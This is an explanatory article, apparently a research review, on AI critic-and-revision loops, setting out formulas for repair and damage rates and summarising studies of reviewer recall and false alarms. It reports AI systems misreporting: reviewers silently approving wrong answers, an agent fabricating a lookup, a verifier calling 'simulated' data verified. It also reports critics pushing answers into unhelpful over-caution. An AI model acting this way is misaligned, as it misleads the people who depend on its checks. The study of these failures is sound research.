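# Missed errors and over-caution in AI review loops, and how a critic can make an answer worse

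## What a review loop is and how it can go wrong

In a review loop, one large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) produces an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises the answer in response. Developers build these loops because a second look sometimes catches errors in a first draft. But the critic can also make mistakes, and a revision can make an answer worse. Anyone who runs a loop therefore needs to know whether its final answers are better than those the first model would have given without review.

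The worker is the model that produces and revises the answer (some papers call it the executor, actor, implementer or fixer). The reviewer, or critic, is the model that judges the answer.

### The parts of the loop

The worker receives a task and writes an answer. The reviewer reads both and accepts or rejects the answer, usually with written criticism. After a rejection, the worker gets the answer back with the criticism and writes a revision. A stopping rule then determines whether the revision goes back to the reviewer or becomes the final answer.

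*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a review loop for mathematics in which the reviewer sees the original problem, the candidate solution, the acceptance criteria and a short summary of the round, but not the worker's reasoning or conversation history. The reviewer can return findings but cannot edit the solution, and the loop ends when it declares the solution complete or the run runs out of resources. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the whole system solved 251 of 304 problems on Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems, compared with 112 for the official GPT-5.6 result. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the reviewer, because the system also had a library of proved lemmas, a mechanical proof checker and very long running times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate every component's effect or fully measure the reviewer's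 mistakes.

Stopping rules vary. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents translate physics into formal proofs, one loop runs until no review comments remain open or it reaches five iterations. A revision in this loop does not automatically trigger a new review, since that could keep the loop going forever.

Coding agents use the same arrangement, but the machine often runs the code before the review so that the reviewer can read the error messages. In automated research, the reviewer can have more influence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that attempt whole research projects. One system, the AI Scientist, runs an automated reviewer over its own papers to decide which results to keep. Another, CycleResearcher, uses a reviewer's scores as the reward for training the model that writes the papers.

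### Who does the checking

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, distinguish self-review, where one model both answers and reviews under different prompts, from review by a separate model and from criticism based on the output of a tool such as a test suite or a calculator. They differ in how independent the check is of the answer. A model that misunderstood a problem while solving it may well misunderstand it again while reviewing. A second model from the same family may share the blind spot, a risk that *The End of Code Review* (2026) raises for security flaws in code. A failed test, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the problem.

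Tools can also catch the reviewer's own errors. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a reviewer proposed a fix that added a new error to the program. The next run failed, so the loop started over and eventually produced a working program. A reviewer without access to execution might have approved the bad fix.

But a tool checks only what somebody has encoded in it. The proof checker that Zhang and colleagues use can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the reviewer still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original problem.

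*Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) separates review within an attempt, before any outside verdict, from a retry after an external evaluator has marked the submission wrong. A retry starts with the information that something needs fixing, which is not available during ordinary review. A system can look strong overall because it retries well, even if its reviewer contributes little.

### What one review can do to an answer

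Suppose a school needs 150 pens, the shop sells them in packs of 12, and the worker must say how many packs to buy. Since 150 divided by 12 is 12.5, the right answer is 13.

| First answer | Review | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | Rejects: 12 packs hold only 144 pens | 13 | Repair |
| 12 (wrong) | Rejects: the division is not exact | 12.5 | Miscorrection |
| 12 (wrong) | Rejects: the division is not exact | 12 | No change, error remains |
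| 12 (wrong) | Accepts | 12 | Wrong answer accepted |
| 13 (right) | Rejects: 13 packs leave six pens over | 12 | Damage |
| 13 (right) | Rejects: 13 packs leave six pens over | 13 | No change, harmless |
| 13 (right) | Accepts | 13 | Right answer accepted |

The names for what follows a rejection come from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), which used them to sort every rejection in an experiment. Only repair and damage change the number of right answers, so a loop can produce a lot of criticism and revision without changing its accuracy. Damage and the harmless case below it start from the same mistake by the reviewer and differ only in how the worker responds. A low damage count may therefore mean that the reviewer is good, or just that the worker ignores it.

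### Two meanings of "false negative"

Research papers use the term "false negative" for two opposite mistakes. If the reviewer's job is to find faults, a positive is a reported fault and a false negative is a missed one. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for code-review agents, uses the term this way in a reviewer prompt that includes the instruction "Find Missed Bugs (False Negatives)". *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), also on code review, uses it the same way. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) does too, for errors that got past every automated critic and reached the user, which happened in 41 of 522 sessions.

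If the checker's job is to certify answers, a positive is an answer that passes, and a false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects. This is the usual sense in work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which an automatic checker scores a model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the term this way, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives it a formula. With r\* = 1 for a correct response and r̃ = 1 for a response the checker rewards, the false-negative rate is ρ⁻ = P(r̃ = 0 | r\* = 1), and the false-positive rate is ρ⁺ = P(r̃ = 1 | r\* = 0).

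A paper's subject does not settle which sense of "false negative" it uses. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) is about code review, but its false negatives are correct programs that the model rejected. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model searches solutions for errors, and a false negative is still a valid solution that was rejected.

Confusing the two senses of "false negative" can reverse the advice. A reviewer should reject more to reduce false negatives in the fault-finding sense, and the *CR-Bench-v2* prompt instructs it to keep an issue when in doubt. The same instruction would increase false negatives in the certifying sense.

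From here on, a "missed error" or "reviewer false negative" means that the reviewer accepted a wrong answer, and a "false alarm" means that it rejected or faulted a right one. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, or 1 − ρ⁺ in the notation above.

### Three routes to a worse result

A missed error leaves the answer as wrong as it was. The harm comes from the approval, because someone who sees it may skip a check they would otherwise have made. *The End of Code Review* notes that a human reviewer who is unsure will typically admit it, whereas a language model may silently approve. Tanveer gives an example from olympiad mathematics in which a weak reviewer praised a solution step by step and endorsed its final answer of 6, when the correct answer was 133. The fluency of the review makes this false assurance more convincing.

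A false alarm does harm when the worker acts on it. In another of Tanveer's cases, the worker had correctly answered 17. The reviewer, which was the same model as the worker, objected that the number of circles through points of a triangle must be smaller, citing a real theorem about nine-point circles. The worker then changed its answer to 7.

Making a reviewer stricter or more lenient can trade one of these errors for the other without making it any better at telling right from wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten recent models review code written by the same ten models. It paired each wrong implementation with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict ones, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41–58% of the correct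 ones. The reviewers judged both implementations correctly in only 4–19% of pairs, depending on the reviewer. These results apply to the information those reviewers had, and a reviewer with better tests might do better.

Finally, a reviewer can make an answer worse through pressure. The reviewer of the pen problem might keep objecting that the shop could change its pack size, that some pens could be faulty, or that the school could have pens left from last year. The worker eventually replies that the school will probably need around a dozen packs, depending on circumstances. That answer is hard to fault, but it is too vague to order from. This is over-caution, which means weakening a claim more than the evidence requires. It matters most for research agents, because their job is to produce claims.

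### Early results: Self-Refine and its critics

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write an answer, then criticise and revise it for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, it reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same models without feedback. Some gains were far larger, as in dialogue writing, where evaluators picked the response they preferred and GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6.

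Mathematics scores barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although it had solved only about three quarters of the problems, so it must have approved most of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation. The feedback suggested an inappropriate fix in 61% of them and misplaced the error in 33%, and the model misapplied good feedback in only 6%.

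Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined the dependence on outside information directly. Some earlier studies had ended the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. The model therefore retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its accuracy could not fall. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy could even rise by chance, because changing a wrong answer at random will sometimes produce the right one.

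Huang and colleagues ran the loop both ways on GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the feedback, for at most two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets of 1,319, 1,221 and 100 questions, and GPT-4 on random samples of 200 from each of the two larger sets and the same 100 from HotpotQA. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

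| Model and test | No review | Correct answer stops the loop | Model decides for itself, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain turned into a loss. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it didn't, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The sharp drop on CommonSenseQA is probably partly due to the test's wrong options, which are plausible enough that a model asked to reconsider may switch to one.

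The wording of that request is another possible cause, since the prompt for GPT-3.5 on mathematics told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wordings on two other models. GPT-4-Turbo still did not improve under any of the three prompts, though some of its losses were as small as half a point, or one question in a sample of 200. Llama-2 fell from 64.0% to 37.5% on CommonSenseQA after one round, even when the prompt said that the answer could be correct or incorrect. The evidence against any gain is consistent across these models, all from 2023, but the size of the harm varies enormously.

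The same paper challenges one of the Self-Refine successes. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-feedback had raised coverage from 44% to 67%. However, only the feedback step had clearly required the model to use all the concepts. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% with no review, and self-feedback then lowered coverage to 75.1%. They also compared a debate between copies of one model with a majority vote. With nine responses each on GSM8K, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%, which suggests that the debate's advantage over a single answer came from the extra attempts rather than the criticism.

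On mathematics, the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that the model could not reliably tell whether its own answer was wrong. Later work has examined when review helps. On 100 olympiad problems, Tanveer found that a reviewer from a different model family raised a worker's accuracy from 52% to 64%, while having the worker review its own answers produced no statistically significant gain.

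## Measuring whether a reviewer helps or harms

Whether a reviewer helps or harms overall depends on how often the worker is right before review, because the reviewer can only improve wrong answers and only harm right ones. A reviewer that raises one worker's score can therefore lower another's.

### The net effect of review

Let p be the share of tasks that the worker gets wrong without review. Let r be the share of those wrong answers that end up repaired, and d the share of the right answers that end up damaged. Repairs then make up p·r of all tasks and damages make up (1 − p)·d, so:

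change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give this formula for critics that interrupt an agent mid-task. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same formula for any extra model call that may change an answer, and stresses that it is exact accounting rather than a theory. It always holds on the tasks where p, r and d were measured, but those rates may differ on new tasks.

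Review helps when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p·(r + d) > d, and so:

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. If review repairs 30% of wrong answers and damages 10% of right ones, the worker has to fail on more than 25% of tasks before review raises overall accuracy.

This condition is harder to meet when the worker is more accurate. A worker that is right 75% of the time produces three right answers for every wrong one, so r must be more than three times d. For a worker that is right 95% of the time, r must be more than 19 times d. A reviewer that damages 6% of that worker's right answers would lower the score even if it led to the repair of every wrong one.

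*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports counts from large samples in which 29 open-weight models answered questions and then reconsidered their answers with no new information, so each model was its own reviewer. The table gives four of the results, with break-even rates calculated from Zhang's counts. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GSM8K is the school mathematics test from the previous section.

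| Model and test | Wrong at first (p) | Repaired (r) | Damaged (d) | Break-even p | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 20.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 35.4% | +25.5 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed its right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but its accuracy still rose 25 points because it had so few right answers to lose, while the larger one's accuracy fell by one point. Some of the smaller model's gain may come from formatting, since Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong and a second pass can fix those too. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test.

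The formula weights repairs and damages equally, though one may matter more than the other in practice. Zhang suggests multiplying d by a factor λ for how much worse it is to break a right answer than to leave a wrong one unrepaired. The DeepSeek model repaired 130 answers and damaged 44, so its gain disappears once λ reaches about three.

### Splitting r and d into steps

A repair takes three steps. The reviewer has to reject the wrong answer, the worker has to change it, and the new answer has to be right. Damage takes a false alarm, a change, and a new answer that is wrong. Each rate is therefore a product:

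r = recall × uptake × repair success

d = false-alarm rate × uptake × damage once the answer changes

Uptake appears in both lines but measures a different rate in each. In r it is the share of correct rejections after which the worker changes its answer, and in d it is the share of false alarms after which it does so. *Precise but Uncoupled* reports both rates for two systems. In a pipeline with a separate reviewer, the answer changed after 34% of useful criticisms and 8% of false alarms. In a group discussion between three copies of the model, the figures were 94% and 29%. An average uptake is not enough to distinguish a worker that picks out the good criticism from one that accepts the same share of all criticism.

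The last factor in d is 100% whenever a problem has exactly one right answer, because any change to that answer makes it wrong. It can be lower for programs or essays, where a worker may rewrite a good answer into another good one.

Some studies cannot separate recall (noticing an error) from uptake (acting on it). In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) used whether a model changed an answer it had been given as a stand-in for whether it detected an error. They acknowledge that random variation or formatting can also cause a change. The measure also counts a model that notices an error but leaves it alone the same as one that never noticed it. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

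When three copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2% over five rounds. Fewer than 2% of the changes started from a right answer, so nearly all the bad ones were miscorrections, which replace one wrong answer with another and leave accuracy unchanged. The 84% figure is therefore mostly not evidence against review.

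### Three reviewers on the same 100 solutions

Tanveer recorded enough detail to fill in every factor. The worker, a small Google model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted each of 100 olympiad problems once and got 52 right. Three reviewers then read the same solutions, without seeing the correct answers, and accepted or rejected each one with a written critique. After a rejection, the worker revised its solution once, and that revision was final. Because all three reviewers judged the same solutions, luck in the worker's first attempt cannot explain the differences between them. A program graded the answers by exact match, so the scores didn't depend on any model's judgment.

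One reviewer was the worker model itself. Another was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open-weight OpenAI model from a different family from the worker. The third was Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems.

| | Self-review | Other-family reviewer | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections of wrong answers (out of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Wrong answers the worker then changed | 32 | 24 | 0 |
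| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejections of right answers (out of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Damages | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final number right | 58 | 64 | 52 |

For self-review, the repair rate r is 41/48 × 32/41 × 9/32, or roughly 0.85 × 0.78 × 0.28 = 0.19. The damage rate d is 18/52 × 3/18 × 3/3, or about 0.06. With p at 0.48, repairs add nine percentage points and damage removes three, a net gain of six. For the other-family reviewer, r is 0.56 × 0.89 × 0.50, or 0.25, and d is zero, so the gain is twelve points. The weak reviewer roughly doubled the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter use) and changed no answers.

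Choosing a reviewer by recall would have favored self-review, which caught 85% of the errors, compared with 56% for the other-family reviewer. But catching more errors would have improved self-review's results only slightly. If it had rejected all 48 wrong answers and the other two factors had stayed the same, it would have led to between ten and eleven repairs instead of nine. The same calculation for the other-family reviewer gives about 21 repairs instead of 12. Both figures assume that the missed errors were as easy to repair as those caught, which is probably optimistic.

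The final score for self-review also doesn't show how often self-review rejected right answers. It faulted 18 of the 52 right answers, but the worker changed only three of them, all of which became wrong, and returned the other 15 unchanged. If all 18 false alarms had made the answers wrong, the final score would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43, well below the 52 without review.

A worker that obeyed every false alarm would presumably also have acted on the nine correct rejections that this one ignored. Even if it had repaired all nine, the score would have recovered only to 52. So a developer who keeps this reviewer but switches to a more obedient worker could turn a six-point gain into a loss.

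Tanveer attributes the low damage to "revision inertia", meaning that the worker tends to leave its answers alone. Inertia can't fully explain the result, because it should have affected right and wrong answers equally. Of the answers that self-review rejected, the worker changed 78% of the wrong ones but only 17% of the right ones. The worker may have been partly able to tell which criticisms were sound, or it may have just worked each problem again and tended to reach the same answer on those it could solve. The section on how workers respond to criticism discusses these explanations.

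### The same review with a better worker

At self-review's rates, the break-even failure rate is 0.058 / (0.188 + 0.058), or about 24%. Tanveer's worker failed on 48% of the problems, well above that rate. If a worker failed on only 10% and r and d stayed the same, review would repair about two answers in every hundred tasks and damage about five, and the score would fall from 90 to about 87.

But r and d probably don't stay the same. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to repair. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a DeepSeek model's. Over repeated rounds of reflection, GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68%, while the DeepSeek model's stopped rising after the first round, at 20%. If this pattern is general, r falls as workers improve, and the break-even rate rises above 24%.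 But a stronger worker might also keep more of its right answers under review, which would lower d. With a stronger worker, a larger share of the reviewer's rejections are also false alarms, as the section on right answers explains.

Whether a reviewer helps or harms also depends on the mix of tasks. Reitich measured repair and damage rates on arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. In one pairing of models, predictions that used one repair rate and one damage rate for all levels were off by less than one percentage point on average when the mix of levels stayed the same, but by about seven points when the new problems all came from one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the average error to about four points. A reviewer that improves accuracy on a mixed test set may therefore still lower it on the part of the workload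 that an operator cares about.

If r and d stayed constant over several rounds of review, the failure rate would move towards the break-even rate, d/(r + d). Each round would leave a fraction 1 − r − d of the remaining gap. With self-review's rates, a round would close about a quarter of the gap, and the score would rise towards 76% without passing it. A worker that started above 76% would sink towards it.

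Tanveer ran only one round, and the easy errors presumably get fixed first, so the real ceiling is likely lower. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) ran repeated rounds in which models verified their own answers. The models could not reliably recognise a correct answer, so they broke more answers than they fixed.

### How far to trust Tanveer's result

The gain from the other-family reviewer is unlikely to be luck. It changed the outcome on 12 problems, all from wrong to right. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a result that lopsided in either direction would occur about once in 2,000 experiments (p = 0.0005; here p is the probability of a chance result this extreme, not the failure rate). Self-review repaired nine answers and damaged three, which could easily be chance (p = 0.146). The six-point difference between the two reviewers'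 final scores could easily be chance too (p = 0.238), and Tanveer does not claim that one was more accurate than the other. The evidence that self-review raises more false alarms is much stronger. On 17 problems it rejected a right answer that the other-family reviewer accepted, and the reverse never happened.

The reason the other-family reviewer did better is less clear. Tanveer's title attributes the result to the reviewer's capability, but that reviewer differed from the worker in both capability and family, and the study has only one reviewer of each kind. A model from another family that was only as capable as the worker might have done just as well, and so might a more capable model from the worker's own family.

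The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of a second try. The worker got another attempt only when the reviewer rejected its first answer, and the sampling settings allowed it to produce a different solution. Some of the 12 repairs may have come from that extra attempt rather than from the critique. Tanveer did not test a condition in which the worker simply tried again, or one in which it was told only that its answer had been rejected.

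Reviewers also saw only the end of long solutions. Tanveer found that a provider's rate limit was cutting off the other-family reviewer on 29% of problems, so he showed every reviewer only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. Some false alarms may come from the missing steps rather than poor judgement. The weak reviewer was sensitive to prompt length and had returned mostly empty text under the longer prompt, so its uselessness may be partly due to the setup.

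Even after the change, 16% of the other-family reviewer's outputs were unreadable, and the experiment counted them as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this can only lower the measured recall. It can also lower the measured false-alarm rate, because some of the unreadable reviews were probably of right answers and might have contained objections. The finding that this reviewer did no damage therefore rests on fewer than 52 actual judgements.

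The sample of 52 right answers is also small. Even though the reviewer damaged none of them, its true damage rate could be nearly 6%, about the rate Tanveer observed for self-review. At that rate, the other-family reviewer's break-even point would be roughly 19% instead of zero, and it too would harm a strong worker.

Finally, the study used one worker and only problems with plain numeric answers, so it did not cover proofs, symbolic expressions, code or research reports. The formula applies to those tasks if someone can define success on them, but there is no reason to expect the same rates.

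### Measuring your own loop

The essential comparison is between the loop and a no-review control, in which the same worker does the same tasks without the reviewer. In a simple loop, the control requires no extra runs, because the worker's first answer is what it would have delivered without review. The operator only has to save and grade that answer. If the reviewer steps in before the worker finishes its first answer, the operator has to run the control separately.

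For a valid comparison, Reitich requires the same tasks before and after the review, a single success rule fixed in advance, and a setup that stays the same throughout. Both scores must also measure whether the answer is right. The reviewer's verdict cannot serve as the second score, because that score would rise whenever the reviewer became more lenient.

Comparing each answer before and after review shows how many were repaired and how many were damaged, which total scores cannot show. Reitich illustrates this with the GPT-4 experiment by Huang and colleagues described earlier, in which one round of self-correction reduced the number of correct answers on 200 problems from 191 to 183. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 could have repaired none of them and damaged eight right answers, or repaired all nine and damaged 17. The two cases need different remedies, because in the first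 the feedback is useless, while in the second it finds every error and the problem is protecting the right answers.

A loop usually gives the worker more attempts and more computing time, so a second control should give the worker both without the reviewer. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, a single attempt by one model solved 56.8% of 4,181 olympiad problems, and a pipeline with a planner and a reviewer solved 85.2%. One model working alone, with repeated attempts after an outside evaluator marked its answers wrong, reached 78.8%, so about 22 of the pipeline's 28 points of improvement were available without a reviewer. The pipeline also used about eight times as many tokens as the single model with retries, and a fairer test would have let the single model use as many.

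With both answers graded, the operator can sort every rejection into the outcomes listed for the pen problem. This sorting also records uptake, which the operator should track separately for right and wrong first answers. Those counts supply every factor in r and d, and they show where a loop is failing. Low recall is a fault in the reviewer. A worker that ignores sound criticism has low uptake on its wrong answers, and many miscorrections suggest that the criticism is too vague or the task is too hard for the worker. The operator should count empty and unreadable reviews separately so that they aren't mistaken for approvals.

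Small tests mislead most when estimating d, because the estimate depends on how many right answers the reviewer saw, not on the total number of tasks. If the reviewer damages none of n right answers, the true damage rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 right answers with none damaged. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a critic on. That is enough to detect severe harm, but often not enough to tell a small gain from a small loss.

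Tanveer's self-review figures include three damages among 52 right answers, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 2% to 16% for the true damage rate. Even if r were exactly 19%, the break-even failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 45%. That range is too wide to use the 24% figure to decide whether that reviewer should be used with a worker that fails 20% of the time.

When the number of damages is zero, the raw estimate of d and the break-even rate are also zero, so review would appear worthwhile for any worker that ever fails. Reitich avoids this by adding a half to the number of damages and one to the number of right answers, so that 0 out of 52 becomes 0.9%. This gives a more sensible starting estimate but doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Running the same problems several times also helps less than it seems to. Nilayam and colleagues point out that repeated runs on one problem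 are not independent, so intervals that treat them as separate problems are too narrow.

A very good worker makes few mistakes, so it takes many tasks to collect enough failures to estimate r. A worker that is right 95% of the time needs about 1,000 tasks to produce 50 failures. The operator can run the worker alone and grade its answers to get p, then show the reviewer all 50 failures and a random 300 of the successes, without revealing which are which. The formula then combines the three rates. This takes 350 reviews instead of 1,000.

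## Errors that reviewers miss, and where their attention goes

When a reviewer accepts a wrong answer, the worker gets no prompt to fix it, so recall limits how much the loop can improve answers. In the studies below, recall ranges from zero to about 94%, depending on the reviewer, the work and the kind of error.

### Agents that check their own work

Terminal agents are models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the output. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten of these agents three times on each of 89 tasks. For each run, they found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and graded it with the benchmark's official tests. This let them compare the agent's own checks with the true result.

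On average, 32% of the first solutions were right. The agents checked more than 99% of them, for example by running the program or inspecting its output. These checks reported an error in 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the right ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

A check can miss an error because it is too narrow. For example, an agent may confirm only that the required file exists, although its contents may be wrong. Luo and colleagues count that as a "no error" result. In a formal proof task, by contrast, the agent ran the proof checker, which rejected its first attempt and identified the faulty line. The agent then fixed the proof.

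The 52% figure depends on how often the first solution is right. The checks passed 90% of right solutions and 39% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that a solution was right by about 2.3, raising the probability from 32% to about 52%. If 80% of first solutions had been right, a pass would have raised it to about 90%. A pass therefore gives little assurance when the worker usually fails, which is when the operator most needs the check.

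However, checking may catch a smaller share of errors when the model is stronger. The four strongest agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got 41–49% of their first solutions right and caught 49–58% of their errors. The other six, all Qwen models, got 12–32% right and caught 63–72% of their errors. This fits the proposal from the previous section that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Each model checked a different set of mistakes, so these results don't show that stronger models are worse at checking.

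Three language models identified the first complete solution and classified the result of each check, and a majority vote settled most disagreements. On 20 runs that humans had also checked, the individual models were right 77–87% of the time. The models counted an error as detected if a check's output clearly contradicted the task, even if the agent initially overlooked it, so the 61% may overstate what the agents noticed. But it covers only the first round of checks, and the agents may have caught more errors later.

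Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model took over a smaller model's solution, checked it and repaired it. Success on the same benchmark rose by 10–17 points, compared with 1–9 points after training on complete solutions by the stronger model. Practice on the mistakes a worker actually makes seems to matter, although the training also improved the models' first solutions.

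### Reviewing finished code

Reviewers did much worse in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the study described earlier in which ten models reviewed matched pairs of right and wrong code. Their verdicts were correct 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table compares four of those reviewers with the terminal agents. The last column shows Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, calculated from unrounded figures. It is zero when a reviewer rejects right and wrong answers equally often.

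| Reviewer | Work under review | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal agents (average) | Their own first solutions | 61% | under 10% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Submitted code | 23% | 8% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 | Submitted code | 45% | 42% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Submitted code | 5% | 2% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Submitted code | 60% | 58% | 1 |

GPT-6 Astra had almost the same recall as the terminal agents, but it rejected correct code nearly as often as incorrect code, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether the code was correct. An operator who looked only at recall would still rank it far above Claude Opus 5.5.

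The reviewers in the two studies had different kinds of errors to find. The terminal agents were checking solutions that nobody had tested yet. In BOBA, the wrong code came from agents that could run their own tests and had submitted the work as finished, so they had presumably fixed many of the easy errors already. When a worker has good tests, the errors left for a reviewer are harder to find, so the reviewer's recall on untested drafts is a poor guide to its recall on that worker's output.

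The reviewers could write and run their own tests, and in 94–98% of reviews those tests exercised the code. Yet the tests failed the wrong version and passed the right one in only 2–13% of pairs. A test reflects its author's understanding of the request, so it can repeat the same misunderstanding. The written requests may have left out something that the hidden tests demanded, but each request was at least possible to satisfy, because the wrong version's author had also produced a version that passed.

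Missed errors do more damage when later work depends on them. BOBA also gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. After one undetected mistake, the failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points. Some of that rise came from harder requests, but agents failed 9–19 points less often when they attempted the same requests from the original developers' code instead of the faulty code. Agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of the failing tests.

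When agents were told only that verification had failed and were given one chance to repair their work, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. The agents could therefore fix some of the mistakes they had missed, but had lacked a reliable signal that something was wrong.

### Why wrong work gets through

A reviewer may lack the same fact as the worker. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the properties of compounds and materials. The models made no errors on the molecular formulas of well-known compounds, but got 58% wrong for the most recent ones. Asking the models to criticise their own answers changed the error rate for formulas by at most one percentage point. On formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), self-criticism fixed 35 answers and broke 55.

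The same models repaired 80–97% of the errors that a database check flagged, because the check also supplied the correct value. A model that never learned a formula can't reliably check its answer by rereading it. A second model helps only if it knows the fact or can look it up.

Shared beliefs may also explain why the three GPT reviewers in BOBA were more lenient with their own code. They accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37–52% of other models' wrong code, although they were not told who had written it. They also rejected 14–34% of their own correct code, compared with 45–61% of other models' correct code. Both differences are around 30 points, so the reviewers were not much worse at telling correct code from wrong code when it was their own. They may have interpreted the request the same way as the worker, or they may just have favored familiar code.

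Reviewers also miss errors when they follow the worker's account instead of checking it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents cooperate to answer questions or write programs. In 44 of them, an agent verified something incorrectly. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of those 44 runs and a fabrication, such as a lookup that no agent had performed, in another 16. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

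A reviewer that only checked each step for consistency would miss a fabricated lookup if the later steps followed from it. To catch it, the reviewer would have to check where the fact came from. A later section raises the same problem for mathematics, describing a worker and a reviewer that agreed on a flawed proof.

A reviewer may also see too little of the record. In six of the 44 runs, the error began when one agent passed the task to others. A manager might, for example, send its team a garbled version of the question, and a verifier could then correctly confirm an answer to the wrong question. Even a careful verifier would miss this unless it could also see the user's original request.

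Errors also tend to start long before they become visible. In the larger of the two collections Wang and colleagues used, the median error began 18% of the way through the run. A reviewer that sees only the final answer or the last few steps will often miss where the error began.

### Evidence that nobody used

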